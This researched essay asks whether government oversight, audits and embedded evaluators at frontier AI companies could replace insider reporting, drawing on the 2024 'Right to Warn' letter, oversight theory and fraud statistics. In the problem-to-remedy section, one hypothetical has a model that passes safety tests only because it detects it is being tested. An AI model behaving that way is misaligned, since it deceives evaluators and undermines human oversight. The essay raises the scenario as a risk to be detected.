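# Can government oversight replace insider reporting at frontier AI companies?

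## Background: regulators, evaluators and employees as sources of information

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of the information shared about these developers' practices is deliberately disclosed by the developers themselves, whether by choice, under an industry standard or because a rule requires it.

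Government oversight is a state body's legal power to demand information from a company, inspect or test it, and order changes. Another source of information is insider reporting, in which an insider tells a manager, the board, a regulator, an auditor or the public about a risk or a wrong. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of the company. In June 2024 a group of insiders argued that as long as governments do not effectively oversee AI companies, staff are among the few people who can hold those companies to account. This leaves open whether good oversight would make insider reporting unnecessary. The answer depends on who can learn of a problem and who can make a company fix it, because people who can learn of a problem often cannot force the company to act.

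### Who can learn of a problem

Employees train the models, run the tests and sit in the meetings where managers decide on a release. No employee sees everything; an engineer who prepares training data may not know what the security team found last week. An insider who reports outside the normal chain of command, often with legal protection in view, is a whistleblower. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries and found that at least 90 per cent were employees of the organisation at fault. Their broader use of the term includes two outsiders, the fraud investigator Harry Markopolos and the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich. The sample cannot show how problems usually surface, because it includes only cases in which a whistleblower came forward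 and had some success.

The board of directors oversees the managers and can dismiss the chief executive, but directors do not work in the labs and rely heavily on information from others. Their power is also not always secure. In 2023 members of OpenAI's board voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour, but he was back within days, with new members on the board, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. Boards may soon have a more formal role in safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cites the White House as saying that six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in 2026 "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

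So far, the binding rules in the United States come from the states. Tam summarises them in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and file incident reports, which notify a regulator that something harmful or dangerous has happened. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

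An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the company that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. This work is often called auditing, but strictly an audit is a check of a company's conduct against a stated standard by someone who did not do the work, and the standards for frontier AI are still being developed. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed a law on standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators, and asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define an adequate AI audit at all. Johnson also points to conflicts of interest among evaluators, who audit systems on behalf of the companies that build them.

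An embedded evaluator works for an outside evaluation organization but is based inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a team of six, with company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. By stating this aim, Anthropic, which is well placed to know, acknowledges that the gap exists.

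Everyone else, including users, people harmed by a model, academic researchers and journalists, has no special access. They can study what a released model does and read what the company publishes. Some learn much more, but journalists' stories about a company's internal affairs often begin with an insider, so the press is only partly a separate source. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a commentary that calls for more pressure on the industry, lists investigative journalists, well-informed critics and staff who object from within among those who hold companies to account.

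### The 2024 letter

Thirteen AI company insiders signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024. TIME reported that eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Three senior AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter but were not signatories.

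Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the senior researchers who had led the company's work on managing the risks of very powerful models, left in May. Neither signed the letter, but their exits pushed other former employees to speak, according to the NZ Herald. The group's lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, who had earlier advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, worked without a fee.

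The signatories asked advanced AI companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by holding back money or shares that a person has already earned.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
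3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with those same bodies or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first commitment would rule out contracts such as non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one. Retaliation means dismissal, loss of pay or equity, or other harm done to someone for reporting. The signatories accepted a limit on the fourth commitment: once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public. Until then, the signatories wrote, employees should keep the freedom to report to the public.

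The group addressed all four requests to companies rather than legislators, though it also wanted regulation. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that "some sort of democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

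### From a problem to a remedy

Before a problem is fixed, someone has to notice it, understand what it means and report it. Then the person who receives the report has to believe it, and someone with the power to act has to do so.

Psychologists describe a similar sequence for emergencies. *Empowering bystanders*, a paper on bullying in universities, lists five steps: a bystander notices an event, interprets it as a real problem, accepts personal responsibility, decides how to help, and acts. Failure at an early step halts the process. Research on whistleblowing starts later in the sequence. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) begins with members of an organisation who already believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, and continues through to how those in authority react. Both accounts are needed for an AI company, because an engineer who notices something wrong can rarely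 fix it without those in authority.

Suppose a new model behaves well in safety tests only because it detects signs that it is being tested. The logs that would reveal this may go unread, or an engineer may read them and mistake the odd result for a bug. Even if she understands it, she may keep quiet because she fears for her job or assumes that one of the six colleagues with the same logs will speak up. If she does report it, her manager may have heard too many false alarms that month to take her seriously, and a regulator may have no staff who can follow the evidence. She may finally convince a journalist, who can publish the story but has no power to stop a release.

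Detection means that someone outside company management learns that a problem exists, whether or not anyone then acts. One of Kokotajlo's stories, reported by the NZ Herald, is an example of detection without remedy, if it is true. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this, saying that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, so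 his account is weak evidence about Bing, but it does show how users, a review body and an employee might each know about part of the same problem.

In Beri and Baker's sample of real cases, many whistleblowers reported several times without effect. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside it, but by the last report, over 80 per cent had gone outside. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

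Fewer people have the power to act than have the relevant knowledge. Managers have that power, and so does a board that is willing to use it. A regulator has whatever power the law gives it. Evaluators can usually only publish and advise. Employees have no formal authority over a release, but they can refuse to work on it or leave, and Wiblin argues that companies take this seriously because they fear losing talent.

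### Six kinds of problem

A source that readily catches a security flaw may have no view at all of a broken promise. The problems that matter at a frontier AI company fall into six kinds:

- (a) What a model can do or tends to do. Example: a model can break into computer networks, and its developer's tests have understated how well.
- (b) How a company uses an unreleased model internally. Example: a model that the public has never seen writes and runs code on the company's own servers, and hardly anyone checks the results.
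- (c) Weak security. Example: a contractor could copy the files that make up a model and pass them to a foreign government.
- (d) Company conduct, such as broken commitments, misleading reports or pressure to release. Example: a manager cuts safety testing short to meet a launch date.
- (e) Patterns visible only by comparing companies. Example: three companies each see the same strange behaviour in their own models, and each takes it for a local fault.
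- (f) Hazards that nobody has noticed. Example: a model has a dangerous skill for which no one has thought to write a test.

Internal deployment is the usual term for a company's own use of a model, whether or not the company ever releases it. Outsiders have seen little of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used inside the companies would pursue aims their developers did not intend. Because four companies took part, the exercise also offered a chance to see inside more than one company, which an employee of a single company seldom gets.

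Insiders can threaten a company's security as well as warn of threats to it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. It proposes that companies describe their defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. Even an accurate report on these weaknesses may therefore be unsuitable for the public.

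A different difficulty with company conduct is that people can know the facts and still disagree about whether anything is wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol. Commitments are also open to interpretation. In September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. The pledge and the agreements were both public, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of what Altman had pledged.

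Hazards that nobody has noticed are different again, since no one can report what no one knows. Somebody has to go looking.

### Substitutes and complements

One channel of information substitutes for another if it reveals the same problems. A second smoke alarm in the same room is a substitute for the first, so it adds little unless the first fails. Two channels are complements if one makes the other more useful, as a smoke alarm does for a fire brigade.

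If government inspectors would find every unlocked server that an employee might have reported, inspection is a substitute for insider reporting on that problem. If an employee tells inspectors which records to ask for, and the inspectors can compel the company to hand them over, the two are complements because each makes the other more effective. Beri and Baker are describing complements when they call whistleblower programmes a possible "force multiplier" for AI regulation, because a rule does more good if someone is likely to report those who break it. Inspection and insider reporting can be substitutes for detecting weak security and complements for detecting company misconduct, so they have to be compared separately for each problem.

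## The argument that insiders are needed, step by step

Before making their four requests, the signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave their reasons in five short paragraphs. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how great the risks of different harms are.
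2. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
3. Nobody can rely on all of the companies to share it voluntarily.
4. Governments do not effectively oversee the companies.
5. Therefore current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public.

The signatories did not expect the companies to fix this themselves. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance would not change those incentives. For instance, a nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI's business at the time.

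The argument also depends on an unlisted step, that employees know some of the hidden information and are free to pass it on. Without both, they cannot hold a company to account. The signatories assumed employees had such information, but said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept them quiet. Their four requests were meant to remove those barriers.

### How well the premises hold up

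AI companies clearly know things the public does not. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and much of this stays undisclosed. Some of this secrecy may be legitimate, and the same report accepts that companies may withhold details of training data to protect intellectual property, their competitive position or the security of a model. But the argument requires only that some of the hidden information matters for public safety. Outsiders can learn a lot about a released model by using it, but they cannot try out a model that never leaves the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as a separate and deeper problem, because regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what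 they can do or how the company uses them.

The premise about weak legal duties was truer in June 2024 than it is now. Large developers in California must now publish safety frameworks, so the claim that they owe civil society nothing is no longer correct. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that they must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The premise still partly holds, because the company writes the summary, and an official with nothing to compare it with will struggle to notice what is missing.

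Some companies share more than the law requires, as the four that opened their internal models to METR did. There is also an economic argument for expecting disclosure: if outsiders assume the worst about any company that discloses nothing, every company with better news than that has a reason to speak. But this works only if outsiders know there is something to disclose. If they never knew a company ran a test, they can't hold its silence about the result against it. The signatories doubted only that all of the companies would share voluntarily, so one company that refuses, or that stops sharing when the news is bad, is enough to prove them right.

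The premise about oversight depends on the word "effective", which the signatories did not define. Governments already had general powers over AI companies in 2024, including consumer protection law and criminal law, but officials usually need some sign of a violation before using them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem that can stop newer AI laws from working at the same point. To show that a law covers an internal model, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and whether the company is using it. The regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model. An employee could supply the facts without such a demand.

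As for the conclusion, employees cannot literally hold anyone to account, since they have no authority over the company, but they can inform people who do. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal gives an example in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article that predates the letter. Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told journalists that it had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. He risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements. He had no power over either company, but his account set off several federal inquiries.

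Employees are not neutral either. Many own shares that would lose value in a scandal, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Others may have a grudge or hold views about AI that most people do not share. The signatories listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI systems, and a reader who finds that far-fetched may discount everything else they say. But a motive is a reason to check a report and does not make it false. If an engineer says that a test took two days instead of the promised two weeks, an investigator can check the dates in the records regardless of her views on extinction.

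### "Among the few" and "the only ones"

In August 2025, Cortese, Hong and Lin made a stronger claim in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*. They wrote that people inside the industry might by then be "the only ones left" who could reveal the dangers of AI. The Trump administration had just published a plan to remove AI regulations, and an attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws had failed. They also attributed to the 2024 signatories the view that employees are often the only people with access to companies' internal practices, but the letter does not say this. A resolution by New Jersey state legislators, which the paper quotes, is more exact and repeats the phrase "among the few".

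*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a LessWrong post, gives another version of the argument, that many AI risks are visible only to people with internal access. This is more plausible, but people can have internal access without being employees. METR's embedded staff do, and a government inspector could too.

One counterexample refutes the claim that insiders are the only source, but not the letter's claim that they are among the few. Users and researchers find faults in released models without inside help. Even in Kokotajlo's disputed story about Bing, the safety board learned of the tests from reports that the product was behaving strangely. The prediction about being the last ones left was soon out of date. California's governor signed a frontier AI law the next month, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes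 that the law protects some AI whistleblowers as well as regulating their employers.

A version of the stronger claim may still be true of particular problems. For example, if a manager tells four people in a meeting to skip a test and nobody writes it down, those five people are the only sources of information about the instruction.

### What the argument leaves open

The letter's central sentence begins "So long as there is no effective government oversight", so it applies only when such oversight is missing. Concluding that insiders are unnecessary with oversight because they are necessary without it is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. By the same reasoning, drivers with seat belts wouldn't need good brakes because drivers without seat belts do.

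The signatories' requests suggest that they didn't see insider reporting as a stopgap. They asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to regulators, among others, which would have little point if a working regulator made such reports useless. A reader could easily think otherwise, because "so long as" often suggests "only so long as" in ordinary speech.

They also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, California's general whistleblower statute covers an employee who reports a violation of the law, but not one who reports a serious danger to the public that breaks no law. New safety rules make insider reporting easier in this respect, because they turn some of those dangers into violations and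 so extend protection to the employees who report them.

So the signatories neither claimed nor denied that good oversight could replace insiders. That has to be argued separately.

### The case for relying on oversight

Suppose a government set up a well-funded AI regulator with the right to enter any frontier company, read any record and test any model. Why would the regulator still want tips from employees?

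Such a regulator would have legal powers that no employee has. It could demand files, question managers under a legal duty to answer and order the company to stop. An engineer who suspects that another team has hidden a bad result cannot demand that team's files, and may commit an offence if she takes them. The regulator could also hire specialists in fields such as biological weapons or computer security and give them months to study a model, while the employee who first noticed something odd might be working outside her field.

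Inspection also spares employees the risks of whistleblowing, because reporting problems is part of an inspector's normal job. A whistleblower may lose a job, unvested shares and friends, and might find it hard to get hired elsewhere in a small industry. It seems unfair to make public safety depend on people accepting these risks, and it is also unreliable, since a frightened employee may say nothing.

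An employee who goes to the press has to decide alone, possibly without training, which confidential details are safe to publish, whereas a regulator can receive the full details under legal confidentiality rules. This difference matters most for security weaknesses.

Finally, a regulator can compare companies, which an employee of one company rarely can. It can also visit every company on a schedule, including those where nobody has complained. Tips come only from companies where someone noticed a problem, understood it and was brave enough to report it, and these may not be the most dangerous companies.

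If the regulator found everything, insiders would by definition have nothing to add. The disagreement is over how close any real regulator could come to that.

### The case for keeping insiders

An inspector with the right to read any record still has to know which of millions to ask for, and that right doesn't help with a decision that nobody recorded. The company knows where the inspector will look and chooses who answers the inspector's questions. Employees also see what happens between inspections.

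Audits have a related limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for much more rigorous outside audits of AI companies, concedes that verifying a company's claims achieves little when the claims are trivial, such as a statement that it "thought about safety" before a release. The paper proposes that auditors also measure companies against independent standards. Even with that improvement, it describes whistleblower policies and legal protections as complementary to auditing and transparency rules.

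LawAI goes further, and expects whistleblowers to remain a key source of information on AI however sophisticated the government's other means become. Its evidence is that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since its reward programme began in 2012. The SEC pays these rewards even though it can demand documents and testimony, which is good evidence that a regulator with strong powers still finds insiders useful. It is weaker evidence that insiders are indispensable, because the payments don't show how many of the cases the SEC would have found on its own, or how much later. Studies that measure who detects fraud come closer to answering that.

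Oversight itself may also fail. A new government may cut the regulator's budget, or the regulator's officials may grow too friendly with the companies they supervise. A plan that depends on inspectors alone provides no way to detect when they stop doing their job. Employees might notice, since they would see what the inspectors missed.

But insiders need someone to report to. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI argued that a state's duties go beyond protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, and that handling their information properly might matter even more. Beri and Baker likewise recommend that an AI whistleblower programme have enough staff and money, and that it advise people who are still deciding whether to report. All this costs money, some of which could otherwise pay for inspectors.

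### Patrols and alarms

The United States Congress faces a similar problem. It relies on government agencies to carry out its laws, but its members have little time to watch what the agencies do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves, for example by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let other people complain when an agency misbehaves, and then respond to the complaints.

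*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises McCubbins and Schwartz's argument that alarms are the more efficient choice for Congress. The people who watch the agency bear the cost. Congress can therefore look passive without having given up control, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better before anyone complains.

The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. A regulator takes the place of Congress, a company takes the place of the agency, and inspections are the patrols. In the original setting, though, the people who raise alarms are often outsiders with a complaint about how an agency treated them, so they have a motive to speak and little to lose. At an AI company, the harm may not have happened yet, and perhaps nobody outside knows that it could. Employees are then the people best placed to raise the alarm, but they have more to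 lose by doing so. A government that wants alarms from them has to reduce or offset that risk through legal protection, anonymity or rewards.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, later listed three sources from which a legislator can learn what an agency is doing, each with its own drawback:

- The legislator can monitor the agency directly, but this takes a great deal of time and gives up much of the benefit of having delegated the work.
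- The agency can report on itself. It has the information, but it may not want to reveal it.
- A knowledgeable third party can report on the agency, but that party may have interests of its own and may mislead the legislator.

They counted both self-reports and third-party reports as fire alarms. By that definition, an AI company's incident report to a regulator and an employee's tip are both fire alarms, although the company has more reason to play down the incident.

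Lupia and McCubbins then asked when a legislator can believe an alarm. In their model, a legislator must choose between an existing policy and an agency's new proposal without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. Someone who does know sends a signal. The legislator can also spend resources to find out directly. Any sender could lie, so the legislator has to consider whether this one has a motive to, which depends on whether the two of them want the same outcome and on what the sender would lose by lying. Institutions can therefore make alarms more credible, for example by penalizing knowingly false reports.

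Later researchers found more problems with alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Canice Prendergast on biased complaints: a student protests when a teaching assistant gives an unexpectedly low grade, but never when the grade is unexpectedly high. A supervisor who relies on complaints therefore hears about only one kind of error. They also describe a study of American courts in which a dissenting judge acts as an alarm for the Supreme Court. If the judge's views are too extreme, she dissents so often that the Supreme Court stops listening. An employee at an AI company who regards every new model as a catastrophe would have the same problem.

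Cameron and Gordon study elections, in which challengers warn voters about the politicians in office. They conclude such warnings can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise the accused can call them fake, and many people will ignore them. Few outsiders can verify a claim about an AI company's internal tests, but an inspector with the right to see the records can, which is an important reason why patrols make alarms more valuable.

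### Adding two channels together

How much insider reports add to an audit depends on how good each is and on how far they find the same things. Let p be the share of problems that an audit finds, and q the share that insiders report. If the two are independent, so that a problem the audit misses is neither more nor less likely to come to an insider's attention, then both of them miss a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The share that at least one of them finds is everything else:

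1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

The audit alone finds p, so insiders add q(1 − p). Insiders add less as the audit improves, but they still add something unless the audit finds everything or they report nothing.

An example with invented numbers makes the effect easier to see. Suppose a company has 100 problems, of which 50 can be found by testing the model, such as a dangerous skill, and 50 are in the company's conduct, such as a broken promise. The audit finds 60 per cent of the testable problems and 10 per cent of the conduct problems. Insiders report 30 per cent and 40 per cent, respectively. Now suppose the auditors improve their tests and find 90 per cent of the testable problems, while everything else stays the same.

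| | Testable in the model (of 50) | Company conduct (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Insiders alone | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Audit and insiders | 36 | 23 | 59 |
| Improved audit alone | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Improved audit and insiders | 46.5 | 23 | 69.5 |

At the start, each channel finds 35 problems, and together they find 59 because both find the same 11. After the improvement, the audit finds 50 on its own and insiders bring the total to 69.5, so they add 19.5 problems instead of 24. Only 1.5 of those are testable problems, for which the audit has become a near-perfect substitute. The other 18 are problems in company conduct, the same number as before, because better tests of a model do not reveal that a company broke a promise.

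In this example, insiders became almost useless for finding one kind of problem but remained exactly as useful for finding misconduct. The totals combine both kinds, so they show only that insiders became somewhat less useful overall. Oversight could replace insiders here only if it also became very good at finding misconduct.

The calculation generously assumes independence. Auditors and employees often share blind spots because they went to the same universities, read the same papers and use the same tests. Suppose 20 of the 50 testable problems are hazards nobody has thought to look for. The original audit still finds 30, but these are all the problems anyone could find, so the 15 that insiders report are all duplicates. The combined total for testable problems falls from 36 to 30.

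Something similar can happen with conduct. If auditors learn of misconduct only by interviewing employees who would have reported it anyway, the 5 problems they find are among the 20 that insiders report, and the combined total is 20 instead of 23. Overall, the two channels then find 50 problems instead of 59. If one channel finds a share p of the problems and the other finds a share q, the combined share is p + q − r, where r is the share that both find. When the channels find problems independently, r equals pq. When they tend to miss the same problems, r is higher, up to the smaller of p and q.

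Even with this much overlap, insiders find 15 problems that the audit misses, all of them in conduct. The improved audit misses the same 15. This result depends on the invented rates, and would disappear if insiders were no better than auditors at noticing misconduct. Shared blind spots also leave more problems that neither group finds, and the only remedy is to bring in people who think differently.

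The channels can also affect each other's rates. If employees hear about the improved audit, assume that the auditors will catch everything, and report half as often as before, insiders will report 15 per cent of the testable problems and 20 per cent of those in conduct. The combined total will then be 59.75, hardly more than the 59 from before the audit improved, even though the audit works as intended. A government that weakened whistleblower protection because it had hired good auditors could produce the same result.

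These calculations treat every problem as equally serious, which is unrealistic. One missed flaw in a model that can help someone make a weapon might matter more than 20 broken promises. The calculations also cover only detecting problems, not fixing them.

### False reports and intimidation

Economists have used formal models to study some of the same questions. Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, considers a government that can learn of violations by employing investigators or by rewarding people who report them. In his model, whistleblowers suffer personally for reporting, so a small reward may not be enough to persuade them, but a large one may tempt people to make false reports.

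False reports can become a serious burden even if most employees are honest and careful, because harmless oddities are far more common than real dangers. In another invented case, a company's staff notice 1,000 odd things in a year, of which 50 are dangerous. They report 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so the regulator gets 40 correct reports and 95 false ones, and about three in ten are correct. If a large reward then leads staff to report all of the dangerous things and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, the regulator gets 10 more correct reports but 95 more false ones, and only about one in five is correct.

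Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, found that investigating every complaint and punishing any wrongdoing as harshly as possible is not generally the best policy, even when pursuing a complaint costs nothing. The best policy depends on why people blow the whistle. Someone who wants to prevent harm may report only if she expects the regulator to act. Someone who wants to clear his conscience might report whatever happens next, while a person with a grudge will find heavy penalties attractive. Nobody has good data on the mix of motives at AI companies, so the finding is mainly a reason not to design a system around one imagined type of employee.

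An authority that responds too faithfully to reports can also discourage them, because it makes insiders easier to intimidate. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models three parties: someone who may misbehave, a monitor who would know about it, and an authority that can intervene. The wrongdoer threatens to punish the monitor if the authority steps in. If the authority intervenes only when it receives a report, every intervention reveals that the monitor has talked. The wrongdoer can then easily carry out the threat, so the monitor stays silent and the authority learns nothing.

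Regulators can protect insiders by making interventions less revealing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular engineer has reported her company, and she is the only person who could have done so. If the regulator visits only after a report, a visit proves that she reported. If the regulator instead visits 80 per cent of the time after a report and 20 per cent of the time without one, then out of 100 such companies, it visits 8 where the engineer reported and 18 where she did not. A manager who blames the engineer after a visit then has only about a 31 per cent chance of being right.

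The drawback is that the regulator ignores a fifth of the reports and makes some unnecessary visits. But routine inspections protect informants, whatever the inspectors find, by making it harder to tell which visits were prompted by a report. A regulator that relied only on tips would expose its informants. The protection is weaker if inspectors ask for a file that only three people knew about.

Heavy penalties can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person who might abuse several others, each of whom decides whether to report it. When the punishment is very large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim's decision depends on what she expects the others to do. Their reports then carry less and less information, and abuse remains likely. They suggest a smaller punishment as one remedy. The result may not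 apply to AI engineers, who are not victims of abuse in this sense, but colleagues who each wait for someone else to report first would have a similar problem.

Rewards for reporting to a regulator also affect whether employees report problems internally. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, increasing the reward at first makes internal reporting more likely, but past a certain point it makes it less likely, and internal reporting eventually falls to zero. Internal reports matter because a manager who hears of a problem early can prevent the harm, while a regulator often relies on the threat of punishment afterwards. The best reward in the model therefore balances prevention and deterrence.

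Companies can also respond to rewards for reporting. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) points out that an employer may start to favor applicants who are less likely to report it, even if they would do the job less well. An AI company might, for example, pass over applicants who have spoken publicly about safety. The share of problems that insiders report would then fall slowly as new staff replaced old, even if no one was punished for speaking.

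## Who uncovers wrongdoing: fraud statistics and experiments with inspectors

The worked examples so far used invented detection rates. Nobody has measured the real rates for frontier AI companies, and there are too few of these companies to measure them well. But researchers have counted who exposes fraud at thousands of ordinary companies, and in experiments, economists have randomly chosen which factories got a better auditor or an extra inspection.

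### Who reveals corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had filed jointly, usually after a sharp fall in the share price. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, because lawyers were unlikely to overlook a serious fraud at a company that could afford to pay. They then removed cases that a judge had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million and several other types of dispute, which left 216 cases. The frauds are only alleged because these companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

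For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the discovery, who is often not the person who became famous for it. They credit the exposure of the energy company Enron to a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee known as the Enron whistleblower. They also looked for hidden short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls and prefer not to be seen causing it. If bets against a company had risen abnormally in the three months before the news broke, they credited the short sellers.

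Managers or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of leadership or during a financial crisis. Other people and organisations revealed the remaining 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 cases | Share when larger frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
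| Industry regulators, other government agencies and self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Press | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The last column weights each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed.

Leaving aside the cases that management revealed, employees revealed more frauds than any other group, but still only 17 per cent of them. Their share falls to 12 per cent if management's cases are included. The SEC revealed far fewer frauds than employees did, but the SEC and the industry regulators together revealed 30, slightly more than employees. The industry regulators include bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which supervise what companies make or do, and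 some of them came across a fraud while checking something else. An AI regulator that tested models and inspected laboratories would resemble these bodies more than the SEC.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how hard it is to find out about fraud. Employees and industry regulators come across relevant information in their normal work, whereas an SEC official has to search for it through a mass of irrelevant material. In their statistical analysis, people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a fraud. The effect was no longer statistically clear when the analysis gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a big enough scandal justifies a difficult search. The press also does much better in the large cases, where it accounts for almost a quarter of the total.

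The employees' share is probably too low. The researchers credited the press only when a story cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the journalist. They also could not rule out secret tips to analysts and regulators. But the figures miss much of what auditors do, too. If a company corrects its draft accounts after an auditor objects, or its board stops a fraud early, there is no public fraud to count.

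### Rewards, risks and a change in the rules

Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in industries that receive a lot of government money, such as healthcare. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 per cent) but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 per cent). The difference remained when the researchers allowed for regulation and for the number of management layers typical of companies in each industry.

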